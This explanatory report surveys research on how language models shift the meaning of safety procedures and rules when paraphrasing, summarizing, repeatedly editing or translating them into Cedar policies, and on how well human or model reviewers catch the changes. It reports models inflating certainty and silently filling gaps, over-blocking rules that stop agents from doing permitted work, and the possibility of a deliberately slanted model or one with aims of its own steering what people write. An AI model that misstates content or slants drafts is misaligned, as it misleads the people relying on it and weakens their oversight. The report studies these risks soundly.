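These rewrites show what could happen, but not how often it does. The closest experiments used medical reports, scientific findings, student essays and ordinary working documents, so their results apply to safety procedures, operating policies and regulations only by analogy.

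In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models preserve the certainty of a text when they reword it. They asked five models to paraphrase 800 sentences from radiology reports and 397 sentences stating scientific findings. Another model then judged whether each paraphrase sounded more or less certain than its source. The analogy with hazard analyses is fairly close, since they often have to express uncertainty.

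The models changed the certainty of 24% to 38% of the radiology sentences and 38% to 64% of the scientific ones. Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. In one example, a report listed chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, and the paraphrase presented it as the cause. The same kind of change could happen in a hazard analysis. If "the relief valve appears large enough" becomes "the relief valve is large enough", the next engineer has less reason to check the valve.

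The percentages depend on fine judgments, and 129 people who compared some of the same pairs of texts had low agreement. The models also did much better on whole radiology reports, where they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of sentences, though the researchers have not fully validated that measurement. In a procedure of 100 sentences, that rate would mean two to five changes, compared with 24 to 38 at the rate for single sentences. Even two changes could matter if one of them affects the hatch clause.

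Summaries can also apply a statement to more cases than the original did. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without stating a quantity, changed a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

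A broad conclusion appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts and in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in language models' summaries of full medical articles than in experts' summaries of the same articles. Some models did much better, and the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

People at the Moerdijk plant made a similar change of tense without a model. They went from "ethylbenzene did not react with the catalyst we tested", which was true, to "ethylbenzene does not react with the catalyst", which became false when the catalyst's composition changed. A model that summarizes old test reports could make the same mistake, and the summary would not show that the original claim was narrower.

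Of the three changes, turning findings into recommendations is the most worrying for anyone drafting rules. An incident report might record that a crew vented the vessel through a side line because the main vent had blocked. A summary that recommends venting through the side line would turn the crew's improvisation into an instruction. However, Peters and Chin-Yee saw models drop a quantity more often than they saw them turn a finding into a recommendation.

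Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, come closest to showing a change in a text's priorities. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had three models revise them. Some instructions let a model rework the whole essay, while others limited it to necessary corrections or to grammar. The researchers then compared the results with the students' own revisions.

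The models' revisions changed the essays' meaning more than the students' revisions did, and in a common direction rather than various ones, even when the instruction was to make minimal edits. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for the cars because their advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked to edit the grammar, reversed the comparison, deleted "perhaps" and added that the country was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". A similar edit to a safety policy would turn a prohibition into conditional permission.

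The models told to fix only the grammar also received an expert's comments on each essay. Some of these comments concerned the essay's claims and evidence, and a model might have acted on them. But the models also moved essays in a common direction when they made general revisions without the comments. An essay gives an editor more room for changes than a rule does, since its author is trying to persuade. A model might edit a numbered safety step more cautiously, but the study did not test that.

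### What repeated editing does

People can rewrite a procedure many times to shorten it, update it or adapt it for a different site. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output five times. Most of the change in the scientific findings came in the first round, but the change in the radiology sentences kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five. The share that became less certain stayed almost the same, so the later changes did not cancel the earlier ones.

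Translation can also distort meaning. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes chains in which models translated a news article into another language and back. Distortion often increased when the researchers added languages or models. A company creates a short chain of this kind when it translates a procedure for several countries and then revises one of the translations.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) is the largest test of repeated editing, covering 19 models and 52 kinds of professional document. The researchers gave the models pairs of instructions in which the second reversed the first. For example, a model might split an organization's accounts into separate files by category, then merge them back in date order. A perfect editor would return the original document, so the researchers could measure the damage without writing a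 correct answer for each task.

GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had lost only 3% to 6% of the content after the first such pair of edits, but about a quarter on average after ten pairs, or 20 edits. A model would return the document almost intact several times and then lose a tenth of it or more in a single pair of edits. These large losses accounted for about 80% of the total. If a company tests a model on a few edits and sees no problem, that is therefore weak evidence that the model will preserve a document over 20 edits.

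The weaker models mainly deleted content, while the stronger ones mainly altered it. Alterations are probably harder to spot, because a missing step can leave a gap in the numbering and a wrong quantity leaves no such sign.

Of the documents that Laban and colleagues describe, a recipe is most like a standard operating procedure, because it has quantities and a sequence of steps. Models did worse on natural-language documents, which include recipes, than on computer code. The scoring was based on meaning, so a model lost no points for writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g, but it lost many for writing 800 g.

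The test is harder than most revisions of a procedure. Many tasks required reorganizing the whole document, and models did better on local changes to the wording. The models also had to ignore several related files they did not need. GPT-4o, from November 2024, preserved about 15% of the content after 20 edits, while GPT 5.4, from March 2026, preserved about 72%, and developers have released stronger models since. The results are best read as a warning about long sequences of unreviewed edits, not as an error rate for today's models.

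A model with editing tools could change one word and leave the rest of the file alone. But when Laban and colleagues gave four models a basic set of these tools, the models did slightly worse than without them, partly because they often rewrote whole files anyway. Better-designed tools might help. For the hatch clause, the safest edit is one that software applies only to the chosen sentence.

### Must, should and may

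The little evidence available does not support the fear that a model drafting rules will soften "must" into "should". In *The Deontic Gap*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) counted words of obligation in texts by people and by models, including short narratives, fiction, answers to questions, student essays and personal advice. Models used fewer of these words overall, mainly because they used "should", "have to" and "had to" less often. They used "must", "cannot" and other more formal words about as often as people did, or more often.

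Hart and colleagues think this is because models learn largely from edited prose. They compared the models' texts with books published between 1920 and 2022 and found that the models' use of these words fell within the range for books, while people writing informally today often exceeded it.

The study measured how often the words appear in new text, not what happens to a particular "must" when a text is rewritten. Its text also included stories and personal advice, which rarely impose duties on anyone. Still, models used "need to" at least as often as people did when giving instructions or answering questions, and this could matter to someone drafting a procedure. A company's manual may define "must" as mandatory and "should" as advisory without mentioning "need to". A worker who reads "you need to isolate the feed valve" would then have to guess whether the step is mandatory.

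Removing the binding word may weaken a rule more than it appears to. Hart and colleagues cite an experiment by Kuang and Bicchieri (2024), who found that people complied more when told what they should do than when given a description of the same norm. By that reasoning, "the operator isolates the feed valve" would affect behaviour less than the original clause, although many procedures use this style.

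"May" has been studied less. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) examines how "must", "ought to", "should" and "have to" affect models' judgments about what is obligatory, but it leaves out "may" because it often gives permission. In the study by Belem and colleagues, "may" means that something is possible. Neither study therefore tested "may" as the hatch clause uses it, to give one person the power to make exceptions.

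### Why a rewrite might drift

One likely cause is the text that models learn from. *From 'May' to 'Is'* notes that science journalism favours confident statements, while radiology reports have established ways of expressing doubt, and suggests that models pick up the habits of each kind of writing. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* similarly argues that the way people have written about a policy problem may shape what a model writes about it. If most of the procedures in a model's training data let a supervisor "or designee" approve exceptions, the model may add a designee to a clause that someone deliberately wrote without one.

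A second possible cause is later training, in which developers adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work on question answering in which models began to favor confident wording after this stage, and in which answers that expressed doubt had received lower ratings. That work did not involve rewriting, so it doesn't prove that this training is the cause here. Belem and colleagues also checked whether models strengthen the claims they agree with and found no meaningful link.

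Models also tend to go along with what the user seems to want. *Some First Principles* describes how, over a long conversation, a model can start treating something the user said early on as established fact. A manager might begin by complaining that the hatch checks slow everything down, and ten requests later the model may be drafting as if everyone agreed that the checks were the problem. The essay describes how models behave in general and does not report a test on drafting rules.

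A model that has to shorten a text has a legitimate reason to remove words, and qualifications such as the "only" in the hatch clause are easy to cut because the main point survives without them. But models still tended to raise certainty when Belem and colleagues compared paraphrases of similar length, so shortening is only part of the explanation.

The remaining cause is that users may accept whatever the model offers. Kingsland's backflow ordinance grew through a series of accepted offers. In a trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o mini. About half of those 55 had the model generate much of the text. Their essays were 69% more likely to stay neutral than essays by people without a model. These heavy users reported that the essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with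 them as the people who wrote alone.

The study assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how much to rely on it. People with no strong opinion may have delegated more, which would also produce more neutral essays. The finding about satisfaction still suggests that people do not necessarily reject a draft that fails to express their view.

Instructions can reduce some of this drift, but general ones are unreliable. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models to avoid inaccuracies, ChatGPT-4o's summaries with a broad conclusion rose from 65 to 80 out of 100 and DeepSeek's rose from 46 to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Belem and colleagues had more success with specific instructions to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty. The share of scientific paraphrases with changed certainty fell from 51% to 40%, and the remaining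 errors no longer tended towards greater certainty.

Changing a model's settings is no more dependable. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad conclusions when they set a model's randomness to zero, but Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty when they did the same.

### When the writing assistant has a slant

A model's draft can also influence what the person using it thinks. In an early experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant, based on GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant's slant affected both their posts and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

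Researchers at Cornell University have since repeated the finding on a larger scale. In two experiments with 2,582 people, participants' attitudes moved towards the position of a biased autocomplete tool, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The length of a suggestion may also matter. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites work by Dhillon and colleagues in which AI suggestions influenced writers' opinions, especially when the suggestions were a whole paragraph long. People who draft rules with a model often accept much more than a paragraph.

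These were opinions on public questions. An engineer's view of a pressure limit should be harder to change, because the engineer can check the limit against the equipment. But many choices in a safety document are closer to opinions, such as how much delay justifies an exception. If an engineer adds an exception "where the checks would significantly delay production" at a model's suggestion and later defends it as reasonable, it is hard to say whether anyone decided on it.

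A model's drafts could also be slanted deliberately. A developer could train a model to favour light regulation, or a vendor of drafting software could make it recommend the vendor's own service intervals. A model could also, in theory, have acquired aims of its own that affect what it writes. The co-writing experiments show that a slanted assistant can influence the people who write with it, but they don't show that any company has slanted a tool for drafting safety rules. Mor Naaman, who worked on the Cornell research, said in a statement quoted by Scientific American that bias explicitly built into AI interactions is "a very plausible scenario". Evidence of intent would have to come from a source such as a developer's hidden instructions, its training records or a test in which the slant consistently served one party. A slant in a consistent direction would not be enough alone, since models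 from three different companies moved the essays on self-driving cars the same way and nothing in that study suggests that any of the companies had planned it.

### People shift priorities too

Human drafters also change what a text protects. Belem and colleagues cite estimates that the media inflate around 30% of scientific findings. By their own measure, about 24% of news sentences written by people differed in certainty from the scientific findings they reported, compared with 44% to 75% when models rewrote the same findings as news. The comparison is rough, since journalists may have had other information and other aims. Nobody appears to have run an equivalent test on safety procedures, so it is unknown whether a model shifts their priorities more often than the engineer or clerk who would otherwise do the rewriting.

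Lobbyists use drafting to shift priorities on purpose. A lobbyist who offers an agency a sentence containing "where practicable" knows what those words will allow. Such a change may be worse for the public than an accidental one and just as hard to see from outside, but somebody chose the words for a reason, and a journalist or a court can try to find out what it was. When the change is accidental, there may be no reason to find, as with the 500-foot distance in Kingsland's ordinance on small houses.

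Supporters of drafting with models can reasonably reply that a model can also look for the changes. Belem and colleagues used a model, GPT-5.4 mini, as a judge. They gave it two versions of a sentence without identifying the original and had it choose which sounded more certain. They ran each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, to reduce the chance that position affected the result. The model's judgments matched the consensus of the human judges better than the average individual human judge's did.

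Laban and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they asked GPT 5.4 to judge how similar whole documents were. Its scores agreed only moderately with those of the programs they had written to check each kind of document in detail. The two findings are compatible, because Belem and colleagues asked a narrow question about one pair of sentences, while a model judging the overall similarity of documents can easily miss a single wrong quantity.

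A model asked whether two procedures "mean the same thing" might therefore miss the designee in the hatch clause. It would be more likely to notice if someone gave it one clause at a time and asked whether the binding word, the limit, the exceptions or the person with authority had changed. For a light edit, ordinary software that lists every altered word is more reliable than a model. When a model has rewritten the whole text, almost every word will be on that list, and a second model could help pick out the changes that matter.

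Reviewers should compare each draft with the last version that someone with authority approved. If they compare it only with the draft before it, a series of small changes can pass without any of them looking serious. A rule that a model wrote from a one-sentence request has no approved version, so the reviewer needs a separate statement of what the rule should protect, which limits are fixed and who may waive them.

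## What changes when software or another AI system carries out the drafted rule?

Suppose a model rewrites the hatch procedure and drops the instruction to isolate the feed valve. An experienced operator may notice that the feed pump is still running and close the valve anyway. One operator in the study by Ashraf and colleagues likewise added a check that was not in the procedure.

Conventional software applies a rule literally. A lock programmed to open when the pressure reads zero will do so every time, even if the feed is running. The Mars Polar Lander's software followed its incomplete requirements in the same way.

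An AI agent interpreting a procedure might add a missing isolation step because many similar procedures contain one, or it might not. Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, a post about an Amazon coding tool, cites a study in which models silently filled gaps in their instructions. Instructions with gaps were about twice as likely to give worse results after a change of model or wording. A plant's procedure could therefore change in effect when the company updates its agent, even if the text stays the same.

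### Turning the hatch clause into a rule for software

A machine-executable policy is a rule in a form that software can apply without a person interpreting it. To turn the hatch clause into one, the translator first extracts its parts. The actor is the operator, and the action is opening the hatch. Before the hatch is opened, the feed valve must be isolated and zero pressure confirmed, unless the shift supervisor authorizes an exception. In prose, the clause gives the operator two duties. A lock can keep the hatch closed but cannot make anyone isolate a valve, so the duties become conditions on permission to open the hatch.

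Each part of the rule must then correspond to something software can read, such as a position sensor on the valve or a role in the staff database. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) show in *AutoCedar* how a mistake in this matching can escape every later check. Their system turns written requirements into Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for rules about who may do what in a computer system. In their example, a musician lets her band members download a new album. If the software records only that someone is a "band member", a member of any band can download it. "Shift supervisor" has the same weakness, because a supervisor from another unit would qualify.

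The formal rule, in plain words instead of code, could be:

> Allow the operator to open the hatch if the feed valve is isolated and the pressure is confirmed zero.
>
> Allow the operator to open the hatch if this unit's shift supervisor has authorized an exception.

Cedar refuses any request that no rule allows, so nothing else is needed. But the second line lets the supervisor waive both checks at once, which the prose left unclear. Whoever wrote the clause may have been thinking only of the pressure check, for a night when the gauge fails.

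A solver, which is software that reasons about logical formulas, can then search every combination of conditions for a rule that never allows anything or for two rules that contradict each other. Finally, someone writes test cases with the right answers and runs them through the policy.

One faulty translation loses the exception while keeping its words. A model might add a third line that looks like extra protection:

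> Forbid anyone to open the hatch while the gauge reads above zero.

In Cedar, a "forbid" rule overrides every "allow" rule. If the gauge sticks at 3 bar on an empty vessel, the lock will not open even if the supervisor authorizes an exception. The crew then has a reason to disable the lock.

Another faulty translation leaves "confirm" undefined. The software needs a value for "the pressure is confirmed zero", and the easiest source is a box that the operator ticks on a screen. The lock then depends on the tick rather than the pressure. Connecting a gauge directly to the software would be better, but someone would still have to choose one on a line that doesn't block.

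In each of these test cases, the feed valve is isolated:

| Case | Right answer | With the added "forbid" line | With a tick box for "confirm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge reads zero, box ticked | Open | Open | Open |
| Gauge reads 2 bar, box ticked by mistake | Refuse | Refuse | **Open** |
| Gauge stuck at 3 bar, supervisor authorizes an exception | Open | **Refuse** | Open |
| Gauge stuck at 3 bar, another operator approves | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

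A tester who tried only the first and last cases would pass both faulty versions.

The word "before" is harder to translate. Mondl, Maisel and Brock note in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) that Cedar keeps no memory of earlier requests, which limits the rules it can enforce about the order of actions. If the operator ticks the box, reopens the feed valve and closes it again, the old tick still counts unless other software clears it. Amazon Web Services has since added a second language, Dogwood, for prerequisites and sequences, according to its *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

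### How often models translate correctly

Companies can already buy this kind of translation. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announces a service that converts plain English rules into Cedar, then checks each request an AI agent makes to use a tool and allows or refuses it. AWS says customers can first run a policy in a mode that only logs its decisions, which lets them look for rules that refuse too much.

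In the hardest recent test, the strongest models wrote correct policies about a third of the time. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, gave models 375 written requirements and used a solver to check each resulting Cedar policy against formal limits on what it must and must not allow. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar in 97.9% of cases, but only 33.6% of its policies met all the limits. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 always wrote valid Cedar, and 30.7% of its policies met all the limits.

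In one of the requirements, an exception can have the opposite problem from the hatch example and allow too much. Finance managers could issue payments only during business hours. The invoices also had to be approved, unless the request came from the company network. If a model writes the network exception as a separate "allow" rule, managers on the network can issue payments at midnight. The policy is valid and reads naturally, but the exception, which was meant only to waive invoice approval, also removes the business-hours limit.

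*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) reports a much higher figure, 95.7%. The researchers had a model fill in a fixed template for each of 714 sentences from the requirements of health-record, course-registration and conference systems. Ordinary software then built the policy from the templates. The figure is the share of cases in which the researchers, with help from a model, judged the result faithful to the sentence.

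The two results are closer than they look because the studies graded differently. Habib and colleagues graded one sentence at a time and accepted small problems, such as a name that was slightly too general. Only 77.0% of the outputs had no problems. Zhou and colleagues failed a whole policy for one violation, although the two leading models passed about 70% of the individual checks. If errors were independent and each sentence had a 95.7% chance of being free of serious errors, a ten-sentence policy would be free of them only about 64% of the time.

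Even when a rule is translated correctly, the software that enforces it can fail to apply its conditions. The template in the study by Habib and colleagues had a place for conditions such as "after registration closes", but the enforcement software could not check them. As a result, 98 of the 715 permissions (13.7%) would have applied at all times. The equivalent for the hatch is a rule that lets the operator open it at any pressure, because the pressure limit appears only in a comment that the lock does not process. Habib and colleagues recommend leaving such permissions out of the policy, so that the software refuses by default and the application checks the condition itself.

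Vatsa and colleagues got better policies by settling what the policy should mean before any model wrote it. In AutoCedar, a model proposes a small formal statement for each requirement, and a person or another model approves it. Software combines the approved statements into a target. A model then writes the policy, and a solver compares it with the target. If they differ, the solver returns a specific request that the policy handles wrongly, such as a download of a track still under embargo.

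On 200 requirements with known correct policies, AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the right requests in 178 cases (89%). The same model did so in 132 cases (66%) when it wrote the policies directly. Three of AutoCedar's runs did not finish. In the other 19 failures, the policy met a target that was wrong, usually because the target required the policy to allow something it should have refused. The solver could not detect these errors because it had only the target to compare the policy with. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the system with people approving the statements, so it is unknown how many of the 19 errors a person would have caught.

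This also casts some doubt on the low scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Zhou and colleagues used AutoCedar to generate the limits in their test, and people and models reviewed only a sample of them, so some policies that failed may have been right.

### What the translation can reveal

A sentence can stay ambiguous for years because each reader settles on one meaning without noticing the other. Formal logic does not allow ambiguity, so translating a rule into it can reveal faults that were already in the prose.

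Kiro finds ambiguous requirements by having a model translate each one several times. A solver groups the translations that behave identically, and if they fall into two main groups, the tool asks the user which one is right. In Kiro's example, an app must "remove the record" of a deleted property, which could mean erasing the record or only hiding it. Another requirement in the same list said to keep the record for audits, so the two requirements contradicted each other.

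Some translations of the hatch clause would probably let the supervisor waive both checks, and others only the pressure check. A safety engineer would then have to decide which checks the supervisor may waive, possibly for the first time at the plant. A solver can also look for situations that no rule covers, such as when the pressure does not fall.

The method detects ambiguity only when the translations disagree. If a model reads "confirm" as "look at the nearest gauge" every time, the tool will treat the meaning as settled. Kiro acknowledges a related weakness with knowledge that everyone in a field shares and nobody writes down, such as the fact that a customer cannot cancel an order before submitting it. At the plant, the fact that the feed line can refill a vented vessel may be this kind of knowledge.

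A company can also use a formal policy to check what a chatbot tells its staff or customers. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes an AWS service that does this, called Automated Reasoning checks. A model turns the policy document into logic, with optional help from a person. The service then translates each chatbot answer several times, compares the translations and tests whether the answer follows from the policy. In AWS's own benchmarks the service was more than 99% sound, meaning it almost never approved an answer that did not follow. But the service checks answers against the formal version of the policy. If that version accepts any supervisor in the company, the service would also approve an answer that tells an operator to ask the wrong supervisor.

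Formal analysis can also help people see what a policy does. An earlier study of cloud access policies, *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025), found that models explained policies fluently but imprecisely. The study's tool uses formal analysis to work out which requests a policy allows, then summarizes them in readable form. With it, people reviewing policy changes raised their accuracy on the hardest sub-task from 39% to 93%.

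### Rules that a model reads and applies

Some rules are too broad to translate into code. For example, no sensor can detect whether a robot is about to put someone in danger, so a model has to judge the scene in front of the robot against a rule written in ordinary language.

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers had models write such rules. The models proposed rules to counter undesirable situations found in data, then summarized those rules into a "constitution" for the robot. The researchers tested the constitutions on ASIMOV, a collection of safety questions they also generated. They then had software amend the rules, which could bring the answers closer to the desired ones whether a model or a person had written the constitution.

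The amendments tended to make the rules more general. That helps a household robot, which will meet situations that no rule-writer imagined. But it could weaken a procedure that relies on a specific limit, because "make sure the vessel is safe" covers more cases than "confirm zero pressure" but tells the operator or robot less about what to check. If the rules and a benchmark generated alongside them both omitted a danger, the omission would not lower the score.

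Many rules for AI agents need no such judgment. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues that simple fixed checks can enforce many of the requirements stated precisely enough to verify, without making the agent less useful. The remaining requirements still need a model. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) combines the two to review confidentiality agreements. Models answer small questions about what a clause says, and fixed rules determine from the answers whether the agreement complies with company policy. At the hatch, fixed software could enforce the pressure limit and check the supervisor's identity, while a model judged whether the supervisor's written reason was adequate.

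Mondl and colleagues tested a policy that had passed through several models. Hong and colleagues had used GPT-5.2 to draft safety rules for an AI agent that works with medical records. An STPA hazard analysis expanded the set to 88 rules, and Hong and colleagues coded 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues then used Gemini 3 Pro to translate all 88 into Cedar. Standard software checked the form of the translation, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged its meaning. Mondl and colleagues applied the Cedar rules to recordings of agents at work.

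On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which an agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues take the high rate as a sign that their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded ones, which is probably true. They did not measure whether an agent could still do its job. The rule stating that changes "require confirmation" fired 416 times, but the runs were recordings, so no agent could respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation.

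A hospital that installed these rules would need to know who has to confirm a change and how that confirmation would reach the software. Otherwise the agent might never be able to record anything. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers disable protections that too often get in the way.

### When the drafter, checker and user share a mistake

Suppose one model drafts the hatch procedure and uses "confirm zero pressure" to mean reading the gauge on the feed line. A second model from the same family checks the draft and finds it clear because it interprets the phrase the same way. A third runs the plant's maintenance robot, reads that gauge and opens the hatch. If the line is blocked, the gauge shows zero while the vessel is still under pressure. Neither later model catches the mistake because both share the first model's interpretation.

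A model carrying out a rule is less likely to catch the drafting model's mistakes if the two tend to make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had nine wrong options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

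Buying the checker from another company removes only a little of this overlap. After adjusting for accuracy and other traits, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised agreement by about two percentage points in the first set and seven in the second. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies. When the researchers graded models against another model's answers, the less accurate models scored too high, especially those related to the model that supplied the answers, because shared mistakes counted as correct.

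*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even greater overlap on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. If an organization has several models vote on a draft, the others could therefore outvote the one that spotted the fault.

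*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes mathematically what happens when one model receives answers from another. If two sources are wrong equally often, the one whose errors match the mistakes the receiving model already tends to make does more harm. In the hatch example, a robot would be more likely to accept a wrong instruction about the gauge if its own model was inclined to the same reading.

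Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate how often two models would make the same wording error. Those questions have few wrong options, many of them tempting, while a drafted sentence can go wrong in many more ways, so two models are less likely to write the same bad sentence. Different wording doesn't prevent shared omissions, though, because two models with no information about the feed line will both leave it out.

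A model can also catch its own mistakes if the question is narrow enough. Habib and colleagues used the same model to extract rules and, in a separate request, to judge whether each rule matched its source sentence. The model's judgments and five simple checks by ordinary software together found 26 of the 31 errors. Much of this success may have come from the software, because in 18 of the 31 errors the template recorded how two things were related but left out the permission or duty, and two of the software checks were designed to detect that omission.

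People share mistakes too. At Moerdijk, everyone involved had the same mistaken belief about the catalyst. Another reader with that belief would have approved the start-up instructions, but a new laboratory test could have exposed the error because its result would not have depended on what anyone believed. The equivalent test for the hatch is to block the gauge line on a test rig, put the vessel under low pressure and see whether the lock opens.

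## Do human reviewers catch the mistakes?

Officials in Everett, Kingsland and the Department of Transportation responded to worries about errors in a model's draft with similar assurances that a person reads it before it takes effect. How much protection this gives depends on what the reviewer looks for, how much time they have, and whether they already know what the text should contain.

### What a reviewer has to do

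A reviewer of the hatch procedure has to check its facts, for example by comparing a pressure limit with the equipment manual, and its sources, by reading the relevant part of each cited standard. They also have to look for missing steps and hazards, and compare the text with how the work is actually done, by watching a crew open the hatch or asking the people who do it.

Reviewers need to check that a cited source supports the claim, as well as that it exists. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described legal research tools that often cite real cases for principles the cases do not contain. A draft could likewise cite a real standard on pressure vessels for a limit that the standard does not contain.

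Looking for missing items is usually the hardest of these jobs, because the draft has no sentence for the reviewer to question. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues this about legal drafts. A lawyer can look up an invented citation in a database, but has to redo the research to find out whether the draft missed an important case. The paper concludes that reviewing the output cannot reveal omissions even in principle. That claim is too strong for a procedure, since an operator who knows the feed line might notice the missing isolation step on a first reading. It is nearly right for a reviewer who learned the subject from the draft, as Purolea did.

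A draft can also make a knowledgeable reviewer worse at finding omissions, according to Siddique. If a model's hazard list covers only mechanical failures, the reviewer will easily think of more mechanical failures but may not think of a supervisor covering two units at once. He estimates that engineers spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking the listed hazards, because the search for unlisted ones has no clear end. An engineer who does think of a new hazard may doubt it because the model left it out. Managers who have seen a draft appear in minutes may also allow less time for the whole analysis.

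Siddique puts these effects into a formula, supposing that an engineer working alone would find 85% of the hazards and a model 65%. An engineer who starts from the model's list finds about 9% of what the model missed, so the final list contains 68% of the hazards, fewer than the engineer would have found alone. If the engineer writes a list first and then asks the model for gaps, the final list contains 90% of them.

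Siddique chose the inputs as illustrations and did not measure them. His comparison is also uneven, because it cuts the reviewing engineer's time by 40% but not the time of the engineer who writes first. With the same cut for both, his formula gives about 67% for writing first, which is no better than reviewing. So on his assumptions, starting with an independent list helps only if the engineer has enough time to write it properly.

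### Twelve errors and eight omissions

Suppose a model's draft of the hatch procedure has 8 omissions and 12 visible errors, such as wrong numbers and valve names. If a reviewer catches 25% of the omissions and 80% of the visible errors, 6 omissions and 2.4 visible errors remain on average.

| Stage | Visible errors left | Omissions left |
|---|---|---|
| Model's draft | 12 | 8 |
| After one reviewer | 2.4 | 6 |
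| After a second reviewer with independent blind spots | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| After a second reviewer with the same blind spots | About 2.4 | About 6 |

Omissions made up 40% of the faults in the draft but 71% of the faults left after one review.

Two reviewers have independent blind spots if the chance that one notices a missing step does not depend on whether the other noticed it. An operator and a design engineer may be nearly independent. Two engineers who learned the reactor from the same colleague probably aren't, so the second one's review would hardly reduce the omissions. Even with fully independent reviewers who each catch 25% of the omissions, it would take eight to bring the expected number below one. Helping one reviewer catch more would take less work. A single reviewer who caught 60% would leave an expected 3.2 omissions, fewer than two reviewers who each catch 25%.

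### When the machine is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains in a summary of the research that this bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or overlook a problem the machine did not flag. Most of the available experiments test whether people follow wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes one of the largest effects, which comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 images, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Similarly, a plant manager who found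 a model's first ten drafts sound might check the eleventh less carefully.

Other experiments with experts found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave up a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. Under time pressure, the experts did not follow wrong advice more often, but their errors were larger when they followed it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found rates of 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy.

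The gap between the pathologists and the radiologists is smaller than it looks, because the pathologists' 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, while the radiologists' figures cover only images with a wrong suggestion. The pathologists, the cadets and the public also gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, which may have protected them from its mistakes.

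Expertise and a realistic task seem to help reviewers catch mistakes. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. An engineer whose own safety depends on a procedure has more reason to read it closely than those workers had.

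The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work. Similarly, the Department of Housing and Urban Development's spreadsheet required staff to explain a decision to keep a rule but not a decision to delete it.

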